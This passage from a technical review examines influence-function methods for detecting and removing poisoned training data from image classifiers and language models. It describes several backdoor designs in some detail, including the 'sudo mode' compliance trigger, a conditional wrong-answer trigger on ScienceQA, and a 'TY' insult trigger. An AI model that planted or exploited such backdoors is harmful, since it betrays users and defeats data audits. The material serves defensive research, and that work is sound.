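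| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

After retraining without the flagged images, attack success was below 5% in all six cases. It was below 5% in at most three cases with each of the other methods: EK-FAC, TRAK (another influence estimate), spectral signatures, activation clustering and a detector for unusual frequencies in images.

Precision was low even for Delta-Influence. On CIFAR-100, it removed about 4,200 clean images, or 8% of the dataset, along with the 125 that carried the frequency trigger. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 3,300 clean images along with the 500 that carried the same trigger, while EK-FAC removed almost 17,000 clean images. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds by balancing recall against false alarms on a small validation set. That appears to require some known poisoned examples, which a defender with only a single bad output wouldn't have.

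On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence flagged only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew images, and its AUROC of 0.38 was worse than chance. Yet removing the flagged images cut attack success to zero, while removing the poisoned images it missed left success at 100%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that only a small share of the images in such an attack make it work. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the flagged set also contained more than 2,800 clean images and the other set contained none. Removing only the roughly 97 flagged images that were poisoned would be a cleaner test.

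On Imagenette, plain EK-FAC also removed all three attacks, but Delta-Influence kept more clean data. For BadNet, test accuracy after retraining was 79.7% with Delta-Influence and 68.7% with EK-FAC. The gap in precision between the two methods narrowed when the defender had more misclassified images. With ten images and a vote across them, EK-FAC's precision rose from 22.1% to 48.9%, about the same as Delta-Influence's with one image (49.0%). Delta-Influence reached 67.2% with ten images.

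Tracing from a known poisoned training image is less reliable than tracing from a wrong output. When Li and colleagues used a poisoned image as the query for the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, recall fell to 8.4% and attack success stayed at 100%. The same method worked on CIFAR-100.

### The fragility objection

A defender may not be able to trust these scores if neural networks break the assumptions behind them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the actual effect of removing an example and training further. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15.

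Some of these failures occur even when the inverse Hessian is calculated exactly. In a network small enough for this calculation, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, so none is completely flat. Widening a small network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

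The comparison is also noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the scores are accurate estimates of something other than the result of retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

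1. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas influence functions describe changes near the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
3. If training stopped early, training again also improves the model in ways unrelated to the missing example.
4. The influence function is a linear approximation.
5. Software computes the inverse Hessian only approximately.

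The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new quantity that includes those three on purpose, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the current parameters and $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction for training example $i$ has moved from its current one. In words, the model forgets $z$ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. The table shows how well influence scores on handwritten digits correlated with the change in test loss under each definition.

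| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Later papers have adopted this interpretation, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and *Steering by Influence* (2026). However, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still described the cause of the fragility as unclear. Agreement with the PBRF is weaker for rankings, which matter most when searching for poisoned examples. Rank correlations were 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20, and the experiments removed only 20 training examples, one at a time.

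The reply is of limited help to a defender who plans to delete the poison and retrain from scratch, because the scores predicted the result of such retraining badly. But these tests removed single examples chosen at random, most of which have almost no effect. A set of poisoned examples that installs a backdoor has a large effect, which is much easier to measure. Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of examples in large models for this reason.

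The experiments on FIT and Delta-Influence did test groups, by removing all the flagged examples, retraining the model and checking whether the attack still worked. Their success shows that influence scores can rank training examples well enough to remove an attack, even if the scores don't predict the size of each example's effect. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed, so a defender can't rely on adding up scores to decide how many to delete. FIT avoids this problem by retraining after each removal and checking the target again, which requires several training runs.

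## Whether influence scores find poisoned data in language models

Most tests of influence scores described so far used image classifiers. Researchers disagree about whether the scores are useful for language models with billions of parameters. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) ranks influence functions above methods that compare representations or gradients, and uses them to find toxic training examples, which it then penalises during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. Three of these four researchers later found a case in which one kind of influence score worked well.

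### The negative results

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on small datasets with known bad examples. They took a bad output as the query and ranked the training examples in four ways:

- the plain dot product of gradients;
- LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian in repeated steps;
- DataInf, which averages the inverses for single examples instead of inverting their average;
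- representation similarity, which compares internal states at the last token.

In the first test, the dataset mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was harmful.

| Ranking | Llama-2, 50% harmful | Llama-2, 25% | Llama-2, 8% | Mistral, 50% harmful | Mistral, 25% | Mistral, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
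| Dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 96.0% |

With 8% harmful data, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so on Llama-2 two of the gradient methods did far worse than chance. This suggests that a few harmless examples ranked first for almost every query, which could happen if their gradients were very large. In one example from the paper, the query was an answer about insider trading, and both the dot product and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

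Representation similarity looks weaker when measured by the share of its top-ranked examples that are harmful, which matters more to a defender. When 8% of the data was harmful, only 51% of the method's 20 highest-ranked examples were harmful on Llama-2, and 16% on Mistral. A defender who deleted the top 20 on Mistral would have removed about three of the 20 harmful examples.

The second test used a backdoor in which phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request made the model comply. Li and colleagues planted one, three or five different phrases and counted a ranking as correct if the top example had the same phrase as the query. The gradient methods were right 72% to 82% of the time with one phrase, 31% to 52% with three, and 16% to 43% with five. Ranking by representation similarity was right more than 95% of the time in every case.

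Part of that decline comes from the design of the test. The dataset was balanced across categories, so each trigger seems to have appeared in about 50% of the examples when there was one trigger and about 17% when there were five. Random choice would be right at the same rates. An example with a different trigger also counted as a mistake, although it is also poisoned and a defender would want to delete it. The test also favored representation similarity, because the trigger came at the very end of the prompt, where it probably had a strong effect on the internal state.

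### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues blame approximation error, uncertain convergence and a mismatch between parameters and behaviour.

The argument about approximation starts from the damping term $\lambda$. If the loss is flat in most directions, then

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

and the influence score ranks examples just as the dot product does. This fits the table, where LiSSA and the dot product often gave the same result. But flatness in most directions is not enough. In a direction with curvature $c$, the damped inverse is $1/(c+\lambda)$, which is close to $1/\lambda$ only if $c$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the two values are 0.099 and 10. The approximation therefore fails in the few curved directions, where much of the training gradients tends to lie. The similar results could instead mean that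 the damping was large, or that LiSSA, which ran for only ten steps, had not moved far from the plain gradient.

Influence functions assume that the model has reached a minimum, and it is arguably hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached one. The accuracy of the gradient methods was unstable during fine-tuning, while representation similarity did well throughout.

Li and colleagues consider the third explanation the most fundamental. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but changed attack success by 0.2 and 90.7 percentage points respectively. The size of a parameter change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. However, this doesn't show that influence scores measure the wrong thing, because the scores estimate movement along the query's gradient rather than distance. Two changes of equal length can have opposite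 effects on the query.

Two other features of these tests could explain the failure. The influence scores used the query's loss over the whole response, and the main results came from the model at the end of fine-tuning. Training on the mixed datasets could last up to 50 passes through the data, so the gradients of the harmful examples may have almost vanished by then.

### A backdoor with harmless look-alikes

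Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that two influence scores can disagree even if both are accurate, because they measure different things. Every score depends on which behaviour is measured, how the training data is changed and how the model is assumed to train afterwards. They showed this with a simple image classifier for which they could calculate the effects of a training step exactly. They ranked training examples by their effect on the query's loss, then by their effect on the raw score of the query's label, and the two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of only 0.41.

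They then built a harder backdoor test for Qwen3-8B. The data came from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each response gives an explanation followed by the letter of the answer. Every prompt began with a context label, either "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. The model learned to give a wrong answer only when a prompt had both the "Review Set" label and the note.

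| Training examples | Number | Context | Note | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,000 | Review | No | Right |
| Clean | 2,000 | Practice | No | Right |
| Look-alike | 500 | Practice | Yes | Right |
| Poisoned | 500 | Review | Yes | Wrong |

Code names in the label and the note varied, so the model could not rely on one fixed string. In the poisoned examples, the explanation was correct and only the last letter was wrong. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time. Accuracy was about 94% on clean "Review Set" questions and on "Practice Set" questions with the note.

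The look-alikes matter because a filter that only recognises the trigger would flag as many harmless examples as poisoned ones. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found a similar difficulty with ordinary unsafe data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 conversations, and the gradient and influence methods did substantially worse when they added examples of unsafe prompts with safe answers.

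Li and colleagues compared four behaviour measures. Response loss is the average loss over the whole response, and explanation loss covers only the explanation. The answer score is the answer token's score before the softmax, and the answer margin is that score minus the highest score of any other choice. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the 500 poisoned examples. LESS, one of the methods, adjusts gradients for the Adam optimiser and compares them by cosine similarity.

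| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer score | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, one checkpoint | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |

Gradient norm scored 0.115, against 0.105 for a random ranking, so it was almost useless for finding poison that the model had learned. Representation similarity averaged 0.492 but varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.283. It was also poor at telling poison from look-alikes, as its top 500 examples included 21% of the look-alikes, twice as many as a random selection. The top 500 from TracIn with the answer score included 0.1% of them.

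### Why a long response hides the signal

A dot product between whole responses averages over every pair of tokens, so the other pairs can easily hide the effect of a single wrong token. Suppose both responses have 40 tokens and only the last token of each is wrong. Then only one of the 1,600 pairs compares the two wrong tokens. If this pair contributes 1 to the total, and each of the others contributes an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of the others has a standard deviation of 4.0, which is four times the signal.

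When the answer score is the behaviour measure, the query contributes only its answer token. This leaves 40 pairs, and the 39 irrelevant ones have a combined standard deviation of 0.62. The signal is larger than the noise, even though the training example's gradient still covers its whole response.

Response loss probably does worse than this calculation suggests. A model that has learned the backdoor assigns high probability to the wrong answer, so its error on that token is close to zero. Its errors on the explanation are larger because an explanation can be worded in many ways. The query's gradient then comes almost entirely from the explanation, which has nothing to do with the attack. The answer score avoids this problem because its gradient at the output layer is $e_y h^\top$, whose length doesn't shrink as the model assigns the answer a higher probability.

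The training example's gradient shrinks whichever measure the defender chooses for the query, which is why TracIn's early checkpoints help. In the table, switching from response loss to the answer score raised the AUPRC of gradient similarity from 0.09 to 0.22 with one checkpoint. Using several checkpoints raised it to 0.48 with response loss and 0.87 with the answer score.

Results on two other models fit this account. Gemma-2-9B learned the backdoor well, with 82.7% attack success. With the answer score, TracIn reached an AUPRC of 0.855 on this model, compared with only 0.260 for one-checkpoint similarity. Llama-3.1-8B learned the backdoor less well, with 49.0% attack success, and the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.464 and 0.448. The poisoned examples may still have had sizeable gradients at the end of Llama's training, so that including earlier checkpoints helped less. Representation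 similarity had the highest AUPRC on Llama, at 0.626, but reached only 0.258 on Gemma.

A loss works better than an answer score for some kinds of bad data and some influence methods. When Li and colleagues replaced some explanations with unrelated ones but left the answers correct, one-checkpoint similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. On mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from the loss to the raw class score improved TracIn from 0.349 to 0.602 but reduced LiSSA from 0.535 to 0.421.

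### Removing the examples and retraining

Li and colleagues also removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, a tenth of the dataset, and retrained Qwen3-8B. The last row shows the result of removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples.

| Examples removed | Share of poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient norm | 8.5% | 80.8% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
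| TracIn, response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All poison | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn with the answer score left about 78 poisoned examples in the data, evidently too few to install the backdoor. The remaining 5% attack success rate is probably the model's ordinary error rate, since it was no lower without any poison.

The results in the middle rows are less reliable. Those for representation similarity had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over three runs, so removal must have worked in some runs and failed in others. Chance also affects retraining. LESS with response loss removed only 11% of the poison, yet average attack success fell to 62%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. At least one of those models apparently failed to learn the backdoor even though most of the poison was still in its data.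 TracIn's results with the answer score and margin varied by less than a point.

The method also needs a query in which the attack succeeds. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.872 when the query paired a triggered question with the wrong answer, but 0.061, below chance, when it paired the same question with the right answer. A question without the trigger gave 0.308 with the wrong answer and 0.165 with the right one. A defender who suspects a backdoor but has never seen it work cannot build the right query. Li and colleagues had 500 triggered test questions, whereas a defender might have a single bad output.

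### Combining activations with errors

Representation similarity cannot detect wrong answers if it compares only the prompts. In the test with corrupted ScienceQA responses, its AUPRC for wrong answers was 0.100, the chance level. Li and colleagues then added two signals to the score, one from the training example's error and one from the query's behaviour measure. The two signals together raised AUPRC to 0.984, but neither was enough by itself.

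This fits the output-layer formula, which uses both errors as well as both states. But the result depended on the layer, with AUPRC above 0.97 for internal states from the middle of the network and only 0.320 for those from the last layer.

An earlier method from the same group also combines activations with gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced representation gradient tracing, or RepT, which works in four steps:

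1. Choose a layer, using a small sample of data to find where the internal states change most from one layer to the next. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
2. For each example, record the internal state at the last token of the prompt.
3. Record the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response. This shows how the state would have to change to make the response more likely.
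4. Join the two vectors end to end, and rank training examples by the cosine between their joined vector and the query's.

Li and colleagues tested RepT on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the backdoor test, the trigger was "TY" at the start of the prompt, and the response contained an insult. In the false-fact tests, the model learned to write "Na" for silver or "Korea" for Canada. The table gives the range of AUPRC across the three models.

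| Test | Bad examples | RepT | Best parameter-gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.591–0.728 |
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.050–0.113 |
| Silver | 100 of 1,000 | 0.988–0.998 | 0.588–0.723 |
| Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 0.932–0.962 | 0.540–0.748 |

RepT also worked on a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, where 98.5% of the 100 examples it ranked highest for harmful answers were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS. The same recorded gradients can locate the important words within a training example. In one test, they picked out "Na" in a false statement about silver.

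Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of the other methods partly to the dot product's bias towards short responses. LESS avoids this bias by using cosine similarity, which may be why it did best of these methods on harmful answers.

These tests were easier than the conditional backdoor because a method that compared only prompts could do well. Every prompt containing "TY" was poisoned, and the false statements about silver were mixed with unrelated instructions, with no matching set of true statements. The main comparison does not include plain representation similarity, although in a separate test on harmful answers, the state and the gradient worked better together than either did alone.

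RepT might also struggle with the conditional backdoor, though nobody has published a test of this. In that backdoor's data, every ScienceQA response starts with the word "Explanation", and the wrong letter comes at the end. A gradient taken at the first token would contain little direct information about the wrong answer, so RepT would have to rely mostly on the prompt.

### Reversing the meaning of the query

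Jiawei Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, proposes finding poisoned examples by comparing influence scores before and after a change to the query. For example, if a positive film review is changed to have the opposite meaning, a normal training example that supported the label "positive" should now oppose it. A poisoned example's influence should stay strong and keep its sign, because the example has taught the model to react to a trigger.

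The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" and labelled the affected texts positive. Li fine-tuned T5-small, a language model far smaller than the others in this section, and computed influence scores with EK-FAC. The first version of the detector used one transformation, which put "Sorry, NOT" before the text and "!!!" after it. It flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%.

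A later version used six transformations, including negation, antonyms, paraphrase and a new order of clauses. Li tested two rules on 1,000 film reviews, 3.3% of them poisoned:

| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag examples whose influence varies most across the transformations | 100% | 66% | 79.5% |
| Flag examples that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |

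The variance rule does not follow from the original idea, because if the influence of poison stays the same when the meaning changes, the scores of poisoned examples should vary less than those of clean ones. Examples with large influence scores will also tend to have a large variance, so the rule may partly detect the size of the influence. A comparison with a ranking by size alone would show how much the transformations add.

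Li's claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack is also doubtful. In the test with one transformation, the queries were the 100 test samples with the most poison keywords, which a defender could not select without knowing the trigger. The paper doesn't explain how the queries for the six-transformation test were chosen.

Evidence from other models is weaker. The full method needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. When 5% of the data was poisoned, a simple threshold on the influence scores caught every poisoned example but flagged about 85% of the dataset, for a precision of 5.9%.

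Li also fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on maths problems, 1% of which (about 75) had the answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. A text search for the repeated answer would have found all the poisoned examples. After retraining without the top 100, the model no longer produced the phrase, even though about 60 poisoned examples must have remained in the data. The paper does not explain why the attack stopped working.

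In one baseline, the 1,000 sentiment examples with the highest loss included no poison, which supports the earlier point about learned poison.

### What the defender must already know

Each of the successful results depends on information that a defender may not have.

| Method | Queries | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | A bad output, with the trigger if there is one | Few harmless examples with similar prompts |
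| TracIn with the answer score | A triggered prompt and the wrong answer | Checkpoints from training, and knowledge of which token shows the behaviour |
| RepT | A bad output | A small sample for choosing the layer, and poison that is recognisable from the prompt or the start of the response |
| Reversed queries | Inputs affected by the attack | A way to reverse their meaning, and a suitable threshold |

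The checkpoints are the hardest requirement to meet after an incident, because the defender must have saved them before any sign of an attack. Choosing the right token is easy for a multiple-choice answer but much harder for a long harmful reply or a subtle fault in code. A defender could try several behaviour measures, but without known poisoned examples, the only way to compare the rankings they produce is to remove data, retrain and check whether the bad output persists.

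The defender also has to know which stage of training to search. All the experiments on poison in this section used fine-tuning data, usually a few thousand examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, studied pretraining on up to 5.6 billion tokens, though without an attacker. They trained a second model without any of the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked which abilities it lacked. They then tested whether influence scores on the model trained on all the data identified the removed sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. A defender who deleted them could remove harmless related text and leave some of the source in place.

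## What the methods cost on large models

A gradient has one entry per model parameter, so at 16 bits per entry, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. Storing the gradients of 2.2 million fine-tuning examples would take about 31 petabytes. The Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of parameters, would have 49 billion billion entries.

A defender has to compute the gradients, store them, handle the Hessian (for methods that use it) and compare each query with the training examples. Since 2023, researchers have made the last three steps far less demanding, but computing the gradients still takes about as much computation as training on the same data once.

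### Computing gradients one example at a time

The gradient of each weight matrix is a sum over tokens, $\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$, where $\delta_t$ is the error signal and $x_t$ is the input at token $t$. In ordinary training, this sum runs over all the tokens in a batch. The GPU computes it as one large matrix multiplication and stores a single result, however many examples the batch contains.

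Computing a separate gradient for each example takes about the same number of multiplications as computing one for the whole batch, but the GPU has to store each gradient separately. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, put one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB, so a batch of 16 examples would produce 256 GB. An H200, one of Nvidia's larger data-centre GPUs, has 141 GB of memory. The defender therefore has to use small batches, and the GPU then spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory rather than calculating. This matters less for long examples, because a single thousand-token example can keep a GPU busy calculating.

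One way around the problem is to store the vectors $\delta_t$ and $x_t$ instead of the sum of their products. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a 512-token example then takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. Above 2,048 tokens, the vectors take more space than the full matrix.

The better choice also depends on how often the defender will use each gradient. For a single dot product between two 512-token examples, working from the vectors takes about an eighth of the multiplications needed to build both matrices and compare them. Once the matrices exist, each further dot product takes 1/128 as many multiplications as working from the vectors. The library *dattri-LLM* estimates how much computation each method needs for every layer and operation, and uses the one that needs less. In its benchmarks, it processed on average 3.2 times as many examples per second as the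 fastest competing library, and it ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200s. These benchmarks tested speed on 512 short sequences and did not include searches through a whole dataset.

### EK-FAC and the Hessian

The influence function multiplies a gradient by the inverse Hessian, which nobody can write down for a large model. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with something small enough to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it makes the approximation

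$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x x^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)\big] \;\approx\; A\otimes S, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[x x^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top],$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the left side has 281 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 16.8 million each.

To apply the inverse to a gradient matrix $G$, EK-FAC takes three steps:

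1. Rotate the gradient to $Q_S^\top G\, Q_A$, where the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$.
2. Divide each entry by its average squared value over the data, plus the damping term. These averages are the "eigenvalue correction" that gives the method the first letter of its name.
3. Rotate back.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian step took so little compute that computing the training gradients became the bottleneck, because the method did not store them and had to recompute them for new queries.

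The same paper tried two remedies. The first computed gradients for only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This biases the results by excluding influential sequences that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording. Such a filter might keep poisoned examples that share a rare trigger with the query, but it could easily discard clean-label poison. The second remedy compressed the query gradients to rank 32, so that many fit in memory and could be processed in one pass over the training data. Scores from the compressed gradients correlated highly with the exact ones.

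EK-FAC is still slow for a defender with many queries. Choe and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B with 1 billion tokens of web text, using one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. It compared a query with 12.2 training examples per second, so checking 256 queries against all of that text would have taken 11,300 GPU-hours.

### Projecting gradients to a smaller size

If the defender could store the training gradients, each query would need only dot products. TRAK makes the gradients small enough to store by multiplying each one by a random matrix with $k$ rows, which reduces it to $k$ numbers. This preserves dot products on average. The typical error in a cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for $k=4{,}096$, so strong similarities are still detectable but the error can hide very weak ones.

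The random matrix alone would take 128 TB to store for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 rows. TRAK's software avoids storing the matrix but still has to build each full gradient before projecting it. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with billions of parameters, it ran out of memory on 80 GB GPUs.

Their own method, LoGRA, uses the outer-product form of the gradient. It projects the two vectors for each token before multiplying them:

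$$P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top\Big)P_{\text{in}}^\top \;=\; \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}x_t)^\top .$$

With 64 rows in each projection, the 4,096-by-4,096 gradient becomes a 64-by-64 matrix, and the GPU never builds the full gradient. The projection matrices for the 8-billion-parameter model shrink from 128 TB to about 1 GB. The Hessian is also smaller because LoGRA estimates it from the projected gradients.

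On the same billion tokens, LoGRA compared 79,000 pairs per second, almost 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC. This is the paper's headline figure, but it covers only the query step. LoGRA first needs about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients at the reported 4,696 tokens per second, and 256 queries then take a little under two hours. The total is about 61 GPU-hours, while EK-FAC needs 11,300, roughly 185 times as many. The advantage grows with the number of queries, so a defender investigating a single bad output would gain much less.

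The stored gradients took 3.5 TB. Choe and colleagues note that disk space, not computation, limited the size of their dataset. In tests on small models, LoGRA's scores were slightly less accurate than EK-FAC's.

### LoRIF

A larger projection gives more accurate scores but makes the stored gradients and the Hessian bigger. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shrinks both so that the defender can use a larger projection.

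To reduce storage, LoRIF replaces each projected gradient matrix with a single outer product of two vectors, as SimpleLoRIF does, or with the sum of a few. For a 32-by-32 matrix, a single outer product requires storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

The Hessian is a problem because it grows with the square of the projection size. In GPT-2 small, a model with only 124 million parameters, a light projection leaves 147,456 numbers for the largest layers, and the Hessian for one such layer would take 87 GB. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ along which the training gradients are largest overall, with singular values $s_1,\dots,s_r$. For each layer, the influence score then becomes

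$$\frac1\lambda\left[\,g(q)\cdot g(z)\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\,\big(v_j\cdot g(q)\big)\big(v_j\cdot g(z)\big)\right],$$

where the gradients are the projected ones and $\lambda$ is the damping. This is the plain dot product minus most of what the query and the training example share along the dominant directions. The score therefore discounts similarities that the query has with the training data in general.

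Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on two large models and their public fine-tuning data, using one H200 GPU for OLMo-3-7B (2.2 million examples) and two for Apertus-70B (3.8 million). Retraining such models to check the scores would have taken too much compute, so they took one training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's response rose. This rise is the "quality" in the table, and it can be compared only between results for the same model.

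| Model and method | Preparation | Stored gradients | Time for 1,000 queries | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.546% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.495% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.177% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.262% |
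| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.391% |

On OLMo, the small version of LoRIF cut storage by a factor of 20, to about 40 kilobytes per example, with nearly the same quality as LoGRA (the error margins of their scores overlap). The larger version used less than half of LoGRA's storage and scored 1.8 times as high. Preparation time hardly changed, because computing the gradients takes up nearly all of it.

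Computing the similarity between activations was far less demanding still, taking 17 GiB of storage and 7 seconds for 1,000 queries on OLMo. Its quality score was only 0.144%, but Li and colleagues suspect that the score is biased towards gradient methods, since it is higher for examples that produce a useful training step.

Retraining was feasible on GPT-2 small. Models were trained on 100 random subsets, each containing half of the data, and the rank correlation was calculated between their actual results and the results the scores predicted.

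| Method | Correlation | Stored data | Preparation | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 s |
| LoGRA, largest | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 s |
| LoRIF, smallest | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 18 minutes | 3 s |

EK-FAC was the most accurate method and by far the slowest. It took 20 hours, which may be due as much to the software as to the method, because LoGRA computed gradients for the whole dataset in under half an hour. LoRIF's best result needed 511 GiB of storage for about 119 million tokens, roughly a thousand times the size of the text.

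Most of LoRIF's accuracy loss comes from the low-rank storage. When Li and colleagues stored the full projected matrices and used the same Hessian approximation, the correlation rose to 0.388, almost equal to EK-FAC's, but the gradients took up 2,298 GiB. A single outer product captures only 31% to 39% of the squared length of a projected gradient on OLMo, and 55% to 74% on Apertus.

This could matter for detecting poison, because in the conditional backdoor described earlier only the last letter of a long response was wrong, and that letter's contribution may not lie along the strongest direction of the gradient. Li and colleagues did not include planted poison in their main experiments, so we can't tell from the quality scores whether this affects detection.

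They also cut each example to 1,024 tokens for OLMo and 512 for Apertus. The search can't find poison that comes after the cut. OLMo's dataset trains the model to reason at length before it answers, so the cut may often remove the answer.

### Smaller stores, and doing without one

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses gradients further by storing mostly signs. Its method, EOGP, uses EK-FAC to pick promising directions, then principal component analysis to choose the best combinations of them. For each layer, it stores the signs of the resulting coordinates and their average absolute value, so (0.8, −0.2, 0.5, −0.5) becomes (+, −, +, −) and 0.5. The query's gradient keeps its full precision.

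For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 GB to 116 KB. On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example predicted the results of retraining better than LoGRA and LoRIF did with 1,536 KB. The method also has to store shared matrices, which take 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model regardless of the number of examples. That is a large overhead for a small dataset, since the compressed gradients of a million examples would take only 116 GB.

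Heo and colleagues could not retrain their larger models, so they checked whether EOGP ranked 1,000 candidate examples in the same order as EK-FAC. Agreement with EK-FAC is useful only if EK-FAC's ranking identifies the poisoned examples.

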